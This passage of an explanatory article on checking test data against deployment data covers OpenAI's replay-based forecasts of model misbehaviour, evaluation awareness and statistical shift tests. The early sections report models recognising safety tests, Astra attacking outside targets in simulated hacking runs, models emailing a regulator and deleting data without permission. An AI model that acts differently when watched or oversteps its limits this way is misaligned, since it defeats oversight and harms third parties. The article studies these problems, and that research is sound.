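A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In effect,

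*forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)*

where the three rates "on" conversations come from simulations of GPT-5.4. The first fraction compares two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, so it measures the effect of unrepresentative conversations. In the other fraction the conversations come from the same traffic, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment.

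The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. A fleet could make the same mistake by replaying representative road images through a program that resizes them differently from the one in the lorries.

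The split is encouraging for OpenAI, since engineers can fix a simulation more easily than predict what people will ask. But it comes from successive models in one series, a few months apart, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, which suggests using the most recent conversations. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in how people used the models may not be the only cause.

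In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much while improving the simulation. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations using the same model, and the median error from the environment alone was 1.5×.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a road-sign reader, a language model can often detect that an input comes from a test set, and it may then behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It means that the model itself can detect a mismatch between P and Q.

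Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
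|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covert deception or sabotage) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all the traditional tests, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic largely involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

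The match between real and simulated traffic is an average, so it could hide a difference in the small share of conversations that matter most for safety. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on a model's awareness of being tested, because awareness doesn't always show in a model's output. It treats accuracy when the model is asked as closer to an upper bound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal values, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that it affects their behaviour.

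Some models act on their awareness of being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. According to OpenAI, Apollo had only three days and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

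Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as attacking open-source software projects. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the result overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so the institute doesn't dismiss the result.

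More realistic tests help up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario for another and plays the user and the software. The researchers added a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to re-create tasks from their colleagues' work at the institute. The best model could tell these from the real records only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognised the institute's sabotage tests, mainly because the tasks were more sensitive than ordinary work.

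Souly and colleagues argue that a suspicious task matters less than a suspicious environment. If a real task of the same kind would make a model equally suspicious, the test is still a fair guide to how the model would handle that task. This seems right, but it applies only if such tasks occur in real use and look the same there. Testers can't check that for situations that haven't happened yet.

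Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by having the tested model criticise them and pick the most lifelike version of each step. They then showed the model one test and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the difference would pick the test 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 26% of the time, up from 10%, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked it 7% of the time, up from 2%.

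The models also behaved differently in the revised tests. GPT-5.5 behaved less worryingly, because the original scenarios had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Sonnet 4.6 behaved more worryingly and more often went along with harmful requests buried in routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate one model's faults and understate another's, which makes even comparisons between models less reliable.

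Other developers have begun to check their tests against real traffic. Following Williams and colleagues, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often a new model mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The developers expected a difference there because the model sometimes points out the trick.

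### Replaying work that uses tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that constantly change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that developers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees for which the original code was still available.

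A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task to measure how realistic the simulation was. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra resources. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

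OpenAI has since used the method before two releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use found increases of similar size. This is useful confirmation, though some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of Sol.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap between it and Astra's runs may reflect Astra itself rather than flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol,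 but this can't remove the effect of test awareness missing from the written reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. The closest public equivalent is WildChat, a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations.

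Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private traffic. The WildChat replays correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

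Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When graders couldn't see it, the average error on dishonesty and similar faults rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. WildChat was much less reliable for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned. They report errors for these six about 37 times those for other behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6× they give for a group made up mostly of the same six. Forecasts were also significantly worse on a separate score that allows for chance, so the weakness is probably real even if the 37-fold figure is wrong. It would also be expected from the data, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had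 no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

### Privacy, rare failures and new uses

OpenAI replays conversations only from users who allow it, and first removes account details and identifying information. These protections make the sample less representative, since people who opt out may well discuss more sensitive matters. Because the traffic is private, outsiders have to take the forecasts and the later checks on them largely on trust.

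The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure those that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends stress tests for them. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample more of the risky conversations, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The fleet's developers could do the same with a rare road sign.

A larger sample or better weights wouldn't help with uses that don't exist yet. If a company let its chatbot make payments for the first time, no past conversation would show how the model handles people's money. Testers would have to invent conversations about payments, and they could find out what goes wrong but not how often it would happen in real use.

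## Comparing reference data with deployment data

An evaluator who can obtain a system's operational inputs, such as the images from the lorries' cameras, can check the reference data against them even if nobody has recorded the correct answers. A sensible order is:

1. List the conditions in which the system works and the strata that matter.
2. Draw a random sample of operational inputs and write down what the sampling leaves out.
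3. Compare the strata's shares, then the whole distributions.
4. Measure how much of the operational data the reference data covers.
5. Reweight the reference results and work out how much data they are really worth.

### Conditions and samples

A stratum belongs on the list if the system might do worse on it, or if a mistake there would be unusually harmful. The fleet's list might include light, weather, road type, camera model and dirt on the lens. Software can't write this list. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for a set of dataset-checking tools, describes automatic measures of balance and coverage, but for representativeness it relies on metadata combined with the user's knowledge of the field.

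The evaluator should then draw images at random from every lorry and from the whole year, because even a thousand images from one week would not show seasonal changes.

Some images will never reach the sample, and those are often the ones that matter. Cameras may ice over in the worst weather. Lorries may upload images only at depots with a good connection, which could exclude a mountain depot. If an input check rejects dark images, the evaluator has to sample before the check. The evaluator should record each exclusion and guess which strata it affects, because the comparison can't cover images that had no chance of being sampled.

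### Comparing shares

Someone then sorts the sampled images by condition. This is much quicker than recording what each sign shows, and they can use timestamps and weather records for part of it. In a sample of 1,000, the evaluator would expect about 570 day images, 380 night images and 50 snow images. The 95% confidence interval for snow's share would be about 3.8% to 6.5%, well above zero, so the sample would show that a reference set with no snow has a gap.

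### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing shares reveals differences only in the listed conditions. To look for other differences, an evaluator can use a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. A program first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. These may be simple measurements, such as brightness, or an embedding, which is a neural network's internal representation of the image.

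The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For every possible value, it finds the share of each sample at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. To limit false alarms, evaluators often divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features. Testing features separately misses changes in how they occur together. If rain and darkness each stayed as common as before but now usually coincided, neither feature's test would show a difference.

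Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found another way this test can go wrong. They planted changes in some batches of a 137.5-million-row table from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each batch. The statistic for two columns of identification numbers was about 0.20 whether or not the batch contained a planted change, while the planted change itself produced a statistic of only about 0.06. The test raised an alarm for every batch. The researchers haven't established whether the identification numbers or the uneven sampling caused this, but an evaluator can avoid both by removing such columns and drawing the two samples in the same way.

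#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a function *k*, called a kernel, that scores how similar two inputs are. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use a common one:

*k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)*

Here ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the distance between two inputs' features, and σ sets the scale. They set σ to the median distance between inputs in the two samples combined. The score is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

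*MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)*

where *x* and *x′* are two different reference inputs and *y* and *y′* are two different operational inputs. If P and Q are the same, a reference image and an operational image are on average as similar as two images from the same sample, so the result is close to zero.

A very crude kernel, which scores a pair of images 1 if they show the same condition and 0 otherwise, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Two random reference images match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Two operational images match with probability 0.472, and a reference image matches an operational image with probability 0.5605. So MMD² is 0.905 + 0.472 − 2 × 0.5605 = 0.256.

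With this kernel, each condition contributes the square of the difference between its two shares. Snow contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. The night images would set off an alarm, but the total would barely reflect that a whole condition was missing.

To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the evaluator pools the two samples, splits the images at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how often chance alone produces a result at least as large as the real one.

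#### The classifier test

Another approach is to train a model to tell the two samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and operational inputs, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on one part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
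5. Compare that accuracy with guessing.

If P and Q are the same, the accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), where *n* is the number of held-out inputs. With 1,000 held-out images, this is 1.6 percentage points, so chance produces an accuracy above 52.6% only about 5% of the time. A classifier that could recognise only the road-sign reader's conditions would do best by labelling day images "reference" and all others "operational". It would correctly label 95% of the reference images and 43% of the operational ones, or 69% overall.

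Evaluators often report the AUC instead, which is also 0.69 in this example. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier couldn't tell the samples apart, though a better one might. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the AUC to measure the gap between two collections of text. Its classifier is a small language model, because a larger one might memorise the training texts.

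A small coverage gap is hard to detect from the overall score. Suppose the only difference between the reference and operational images were that 5% of the operational ones showed snow. Even a classifier that recognised every snow image would have to guess about the rest, so its accuracy would average 52.5%, just below the alarm threshold. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the test would detect the gap a little less than half the time, and would need about 3,400 held-out images to detect it 90% of the time.

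The evaluator can do much better by looking at the images that the classifier most confidently labels operational. In this example they would all show snow, and a person could see the problem from ten of them.

In the classifier test, images used for training can't also be used for testing, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the test as unsuitable for small datasets.

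### Measuring coverage

The evaluator can look for gaps more directly by finding the closest reference image to each operational image and counting the operational images that have none nearby. The cut-off for "nearby" can come from the reference data. For example, the evaluator can measure the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour among the other reference images, and set the cut-off at the distance that 95% of these measurements fall within. If the operational images matched the reference images, about 5% would lie beyond the cut-off. If they matched except that every snow image lay beyond it, the share would be almost 10%.

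The reference set has only 50 night images, so even an ordinary night image may be far from its nearest neighbour. Separate cut-offs for day and night would help distinguish sparse coverage from no coverage. The result also depends on the features used to measure distance, since a snowy scene may be close to a foggy one in brightness and contrast.

#### Combinations of conditions

Even if every condition appears in the reference data, some combinations of conditions may be missing. Software testers measure this with combinatorial coverage. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from NIST, explains the measure using a program with four on-off settings. There are six pairs of settings, and each pair can take four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations to test. The paper's four example tests include 19 of them, or 79%.

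Testers concentrate on pairs of settings because studies of ordinary software have found that one or two settings cause most failures. Even careful test sets miss some pairs. Kuhn and colleagues report that tests engineers wrote by hand at the train manufacturer Bombardier covered 78.6% of pairs on average, but only 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way ones.

The same method applies to the road-sign reader's conditions. If the evaluator records light (day or night), weather (dry, rain or snow) and road (city, country or motorway), there are 21 possible pairs. The reference images lack the five that include snow. If all 50 night images also show city streets, "night and country" and "night and motorway" are missing too, so the images cover 14 of the 21 pairs, or 67%.

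A count of pairs gives rare and common pairs equal weight, so the evaluator should also measure what share of operational images contain a missing pair. If the lorries do three-quarters of their night driving outside cities, those images make up 28.5% of the operational total. With the 5% that show snow, about a third of operational images contain a pair the system has never been tested on. The comparison of day, night and snow would have revealed only the 5%.

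Some pairs missing from the reference data may never have occurred in operation either. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a driving simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but not snow in sunshine. Comparing two datasets can't reveal a pair that both lack, so the evaluator should also check the reference data against the full list of possible pairs.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare machine-learning datasets. Kuhn describes their test in *Assured Autonomy*. A model had to decide whether each satellite image contained an aeroplane. The researchers divided each of 12 image features into three ranges and counted pairs of ranges.

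| Trained on | Used on | Pairs in the new data that were missing from the training data | Did performance drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California, 21,151 images | Northern California | 12% | Yes |
| Northern California, 10,849 images | Southern California | 2% | No |

The smaller collection prepared the model better because it covered more of the data the model would encounter in deployment. This result is encouraging, but a single comparison between two datasets doesn't show that the measure can reliably predict a drop in performance.

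Ordinary software fails in the same way each time, so one example of a pair is often enough to find a fault. A machine-learning model needs more than one, because it learns from repeated examples and may read one snow-covered sign correctly and misread the next. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often each combination appears in training data. In its pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes improved models and sometimes made them worse, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect. In a reference set, by contrast, the number of examples determines how precisely the evaluator can measure the error rate.

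### Importance weights and effective sample size

If the reference data covers all the strata but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can give each reference image an importance weight equal to its stratum's share of operational inputs divided by that stratum's share of the reference data.

| Condition | Reference images | Weight | Mistakes | Weighted images | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
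| Day | 950 | 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6 | 19 | 570 | 11.4 |
| Night | 50 | 0.38 / 0.05 = 7.6 | 10 | 380 | 76.0 |
| Snow | 0 | None | – | 0 | – |
| Total | 1,000 | | 29 | 950 | 87.4 |

The weighted error rate is 87.4 / 950 = 9.2%, the same as the earlier estimate that excluded snow. Snow has no weight because calculating one would require dividing its 5% share by zero.

The result depends heavily on the 50 night images. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted images that the weighted set is worth:

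*effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²*

where *w* is each image's weight. For the fleet, this is 950² / (950 × 0.6² + 50 × 7.6²) = 902,500 / 3,230, or about 279. The developers have 1,000 images, but for estimating the operational error rate they are worth 279.

The same formula shows which new images would help:

| Reference images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 950 day, 50 night | 279 |
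| 9,950 day, 50 night | 309 |
| 950 day, 500 night | 1,431 |

Adding 9,000 daytime images would hardly help, while 450 more night images would make the set worth five times as much.

Even 279 is too high here. The formula applies when results vary equally in every stratum, but this system's results vary more at night, when it misreads 20% of signs, than by day, when it misreads 2%. When this difference is taken into account, the 1,000 images give about as precise an estimate as 160 images drawn at random from the lorries' snow-free driving.

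The evaluator should therefore report a confidence interval for each stratum. The Wilson interval works well for small counts:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

where *p* is the measured error rate, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the ten mistakes in 50 night images, this gives the range of about 11% to 33%. With 100 mistakes in 500 images, it would be about 17% to 24%, so the night stratum needs more images.

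When the strata are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the samples apart can supply the weights. If it gives an image a probability *c* of being operational, the weight is *c* / (1 − *c*), provided the training samples were the same size. For a day image in the fleet's data, *c* is 0.375 and the weight is again 0.6. But when *c* is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives 99, so a few images can dominate the result. A very low effective sample size is a warning sign of this.

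### How well the tests detect differences

In an influential early study, Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting changes in data. They altered test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating the images and removing some images of one category. They then measured how often each method detected the change.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
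|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on an image classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best features for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests were the probabilities that an ordinary digit or object classifier gave to each category. A team that already has a classifier can reuse these probabilities. The classifier test did badly with 100 images or fewer, which is expected because it has to learn from half of them.

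Changes that affected only some of the images were much harder to detect. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of changes that affected every image but 25% of those that affected a tenth of them. With 10,000 images, it still missed a third of the changes that affected a tenth of the images, and the fleet's snow affects only one image in twenty.

Pullu and colleagues reproduced these results for three of the methods, with average differences of 3 to 5 percentage points. Their tests on Trendyol's data gave different results. The table shows how often three methods raised an alarm. The larger changes altered 5% to 10% of an artificial label across the data, and the smaller ones less than 0.6%.

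| Method | Batches with a larger change | Batches with a smaller change | Unchanged batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast approximation to MMD | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares data along random directions | 82.7% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD did best, partly because the researchers had set its alarm threshold using unchanged batches. They also used some of those batches to measure its false-alarm rate, so the true rate may be a little higher than 3.2%. A standard version of MMD, run on small samples with its usual threshold, raised false alarms for 98.4% of unchanged batches, though the same program had worked well on the digits and objects. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test that worked well on other data will work on new data.

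One of MMD's false alarms reflected a real difference in the data. The researchers hadn't altered that batch, but the retailer's product collections in it were 19% larger than usual and differed in several other ways.

#### Text and embeddings

An evaluator can use the same tests on text after converting it to embeddings. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier test distinguished research papers on Bayesian methods from those on deep learning in every trial, compared with 91% of trials for MMD and 26% for a faster version of MMD.

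*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that counts how often a reference text's nearest neighbour is another reference text. If operational texts are mixed in evenly, many reference texts will have an operational text as their nearest neighbour instead. On embeddings of research abstracts, most of the tests the paper compares could tell human writing from GPT-4's once the samples were moderately large. However, the standard formula for the false-alarm rate of the paper's own test was inaccurate on these embeddings. Shuffling the labels, as described above for MMD, brought the rate back close to its 5% target.

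No test was best for every kind of difference. On artificial data, MMD was among the best when the averages differed, while the nearest-neighbour test was best when only the spread differed. An older version of the nearest-neighbour test, which counted neighbours in both samples, almost completely failed to detect differences in spread.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, asked whether the size of a difference between sets of prompts indicates how much it harms a model's performance. They compared prompts from different months, groups of users and places in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured similarity with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar texts and close to 0 for very different ones. To measure the harm, they trained models on one set of prompts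 and tested them on another. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a second model, trained on prompts like those in the test, and chose the better answer.

| Comparison | Similarity (MAUVE) | Model trained on other prompts lost | It won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 | – | – |
| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
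| Different places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The random samples are a useful baseline because they show what score to expect when there is no real difference. But similarity predicted harm poorly. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different months, yet the models trained on them lost twice as often.

The study's design explains some of this. In the comparison over time, the second model's training data could also include the earlier months, so the two models had more in common. The score for different places may also partly reflect differences in language. The study was meant to use only English prompts, but its example from Paris is in French. An evaluator would quickly notice this by reading a few of the most unusual prompts, but couldn't tell from the score alone.

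The choice of measure also mattered. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, hardly distinguished the shifted prompts from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in their original training that few prompts were hard to predict.

### What a comparison can't show

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose night images make up 38.0% of the reference data and 38.5% of operational inputs. With 1,000 images in each sample, the difference is 0.2 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. With a million in each, it is more than seven standard errors, and any test comparing the shares would flag it. Yet the extra half point of night images raises the system's overall error rate by only 0.09 percentage points, given an error rate 18 points higher at night than by day.

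Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had long treated as samples from the same distribution. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Random samples from one distribution would differ by at least this much only about 3 times in 10 billion, yet the difference did the classifier no apparent harm. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and report the size of any difference found as well as whether it is statistically significant.

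The features can also hide a difference, because any program that reduces an image to a short list of numbers will give some different images the same list. Brightness alone may not reveal snow, for example. The system's own outputs were the best features in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, but they can't show a difference that the system ignores. If it confidently reads "80" on snow-covered 30 signs as often as on real 80 signs, its outputs may look normal. Using two unrelated sets of features reduces this risk.

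Irrelevant features cause the opposite problem. If the lorries' cameras print the date in the corner of each image and the developers' camera didn't, a classifier can reach an AUC of 1 using only that corner. The evaluator couldn't learn whether the roads differ until someone cropped out the date.

Finally, unlabelled inputs can't show that correct answers have changed. Pullu and colleagues tested this with 20 artificial data streams in which the rule linking inputs to answers changed but the inputs didn't. MMD detected the change in all 20, but only because the researchers included the answers in the data it compared. Tests that compared each input feature separately missed the change in four of the five types of stream, and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data was generated. An evaluator therefore needs a source other than the images to learn about changes such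 as a new national speed limit.

### What to record

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the check and get much the same result. The record should include:

- the system's version and intended use, the list of conditions, and who chose them
- the dates, source, sampling method and size of both samples, and everything the sampling excluded
- the program that produced the features, with its version and settings, and any columns or parts of images that the evaluator removed
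- each test, its alarm threshold, when the evaluator chose that threshold, and the random seed (the number that lets someone repeat the same shuffles)
- the number of images and mistakes in each stratum, with confidence intervals, weights and the effective sample size
- the cut-off for a "close" reference image, and the combinations of conditions that were missing
- the operational inputs that looked least like the reference data, saved for others to examine

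Pullu and colleagues recommend checking seven things before running any test on tabular data: columns that hardly vary, identification numbers, columns with very many distinct values, columns that only rise or fall, missing values, differences in how the two samples were drawn, and the length of any embeddings. The first check alone was worthwhile at Trendyol, where 148 of 158 numerical columns contained only zeros. The researchers had run only that check before testing, and added the other six after identification numbers spoiled the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

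The record should also include two trial runs. In one, the evaluator splits the reference data at random and compares the halves. The test should rarely report a difference. In the other, the evaluator plants a known difference, for example by replacing 5% of one half with snow photographs from another source. If the test misses this difference, then finding no difference between the reference and deployment data is only weak evidence that they match.

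## Validating without labelled deployment data

The road-sign fleet's developers can compare unlabelled images to find out that their reference data lacks snow, but not to measure how many signs the system misreads in snow. They would need correct labels for images from the lorries to measure that, and nobody has recorded any so far.

### The circular dependency

Developers who lack data from the target setting often generate some. The fleet's developers could use an image generator to add snow to their daytime photographs, then train the system on the results. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out formally what this would have to achieve. The developers hold a base dataset drawn from P and train a model on it, with parameters *θ_base*. Training on the base data and the synthetic data together gives *θ_aug*. The synthetic data has helped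 if

*L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base)*

where *L_Q(θ)* is the model's expected error on the target distribution, Q.

This can happen only if the synthetic data contains relevant information about Q that the base data lacks. A generator trained only on the 1,000 reference images has had no examples of snow, whereas one trained on millions of web photographs probably has. But the developers need a labelled test set from Q, not P, to find out whether the error has fallen.

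Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has too little data for a clinical prediction model and adds synthetic examples from a ready-made generator. The model does better in internal tests, but the improvement may disappear or reverse when the hospital uses it in a different clinical setting with different patients. The hospital can't check beforehand whether the synthetic data will help there, because it lacks data from that setting, which is also why it used synthetic data. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency and point out that it affects any attempt to fix under-represented data.

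This problem can be solved because checking a model takes much less data than training one. They suggest, as a rough illustration, hundreds of target examples for validation and thousands for training. Training sets many parameters, while a test only estimates an error rate. If the old road-sign reader misread 40% of 300 real snow images and the new one misread 25%, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 8 to 22 percentage points. Three hundred images would be too few to confirm an improvement of two points.

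### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

The lorries produce a million unlabelled images a day, but estimating accuracy from them is difficult because the same images can be consistent with different correct answers.

Suppose badly blurred speed-limit signs come in only two kinds, those that look like a 30 and those that look like an 80, and the system reads them accordingly. The reference data has 1,000 of them:

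| Correct answer | Looks like 30 | Looks like 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 450 | 50 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 |

The system makes 150 mistakes, an error rate of 15%. The next 1,000 blurred images from the lorries have no labels, but 340 look like a 30 and 660 look like an 80. At least two situations would produce exactly these images:

| | Label shift: 80 signs have become more common | Covariate shift: each look is as reliable as before |
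|---|---|---|
| Signs that are really 80 | 800 | About 650 |
| 80 signs read as 30 | 160 | 62 |
| 30 signs read as 80 | 20 | 73 |
| Error rate | 18.0% | 13.5% |

The error rate has risen in one situation and fallen in the other, and nothing in the images shows which is real. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that accuracy on Q can be worked out only if one assumes enough about the shift to determine how likely each answer is for each input. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

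Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, in which a model gives a list of likely answers. With a million more blurred images, the developers would know very precisely that 34% look like a 30, but still not which column of the table they were in. For snow, even assuming covariate shift isn't enough, because there are no reference images to reweight.

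### Label-free estimates

Methods for estimating accuracy without labels avoid this result by making assumptions about the shift. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several, including that each answer is about as common after the shift as before it.

Many methods use the system's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer, to estimate its error rate. The simplest method averages this confidence, so an average of 95% gives an estimated error rate of 5%. This works if the system is calibrated, meaning it is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. But Garg and colleagues warn that models calibrated on familiar data are seldom calibrated on new data. Medical image models are often overconfident in their wrong answers, according to research cited in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026).

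Garg and colleagues' own method needs only a confidence threshold. For the road-sign reader, the developers would set the threshold so that 29 of the 1,000 reference images fall below it, matching the system's 29 mistakes. If 90 of 1,000 unlabelled images from the lorries fell below it, the estimated error rate would be 9%. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it assumes that the share of images below the threshold still matches the error rate on Q, and it would fail if the system confidently read snow-covered 30 signs as 80.

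Evaluations from 2026 show some progress:

- *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method called POT, which uses the mix of answers in the training data as its reference. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate, and it was less sensitive to shift than average confidence. But 0.1 is ten percentage points, which is more than the road-sign reader's whole error rate in conditions without snow.
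- *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool for medical images that calibrates confidence separately for each category. Its estimates were stable in most scenarios. Its designers intended it mainly for changes in how hospitals acquire the images.
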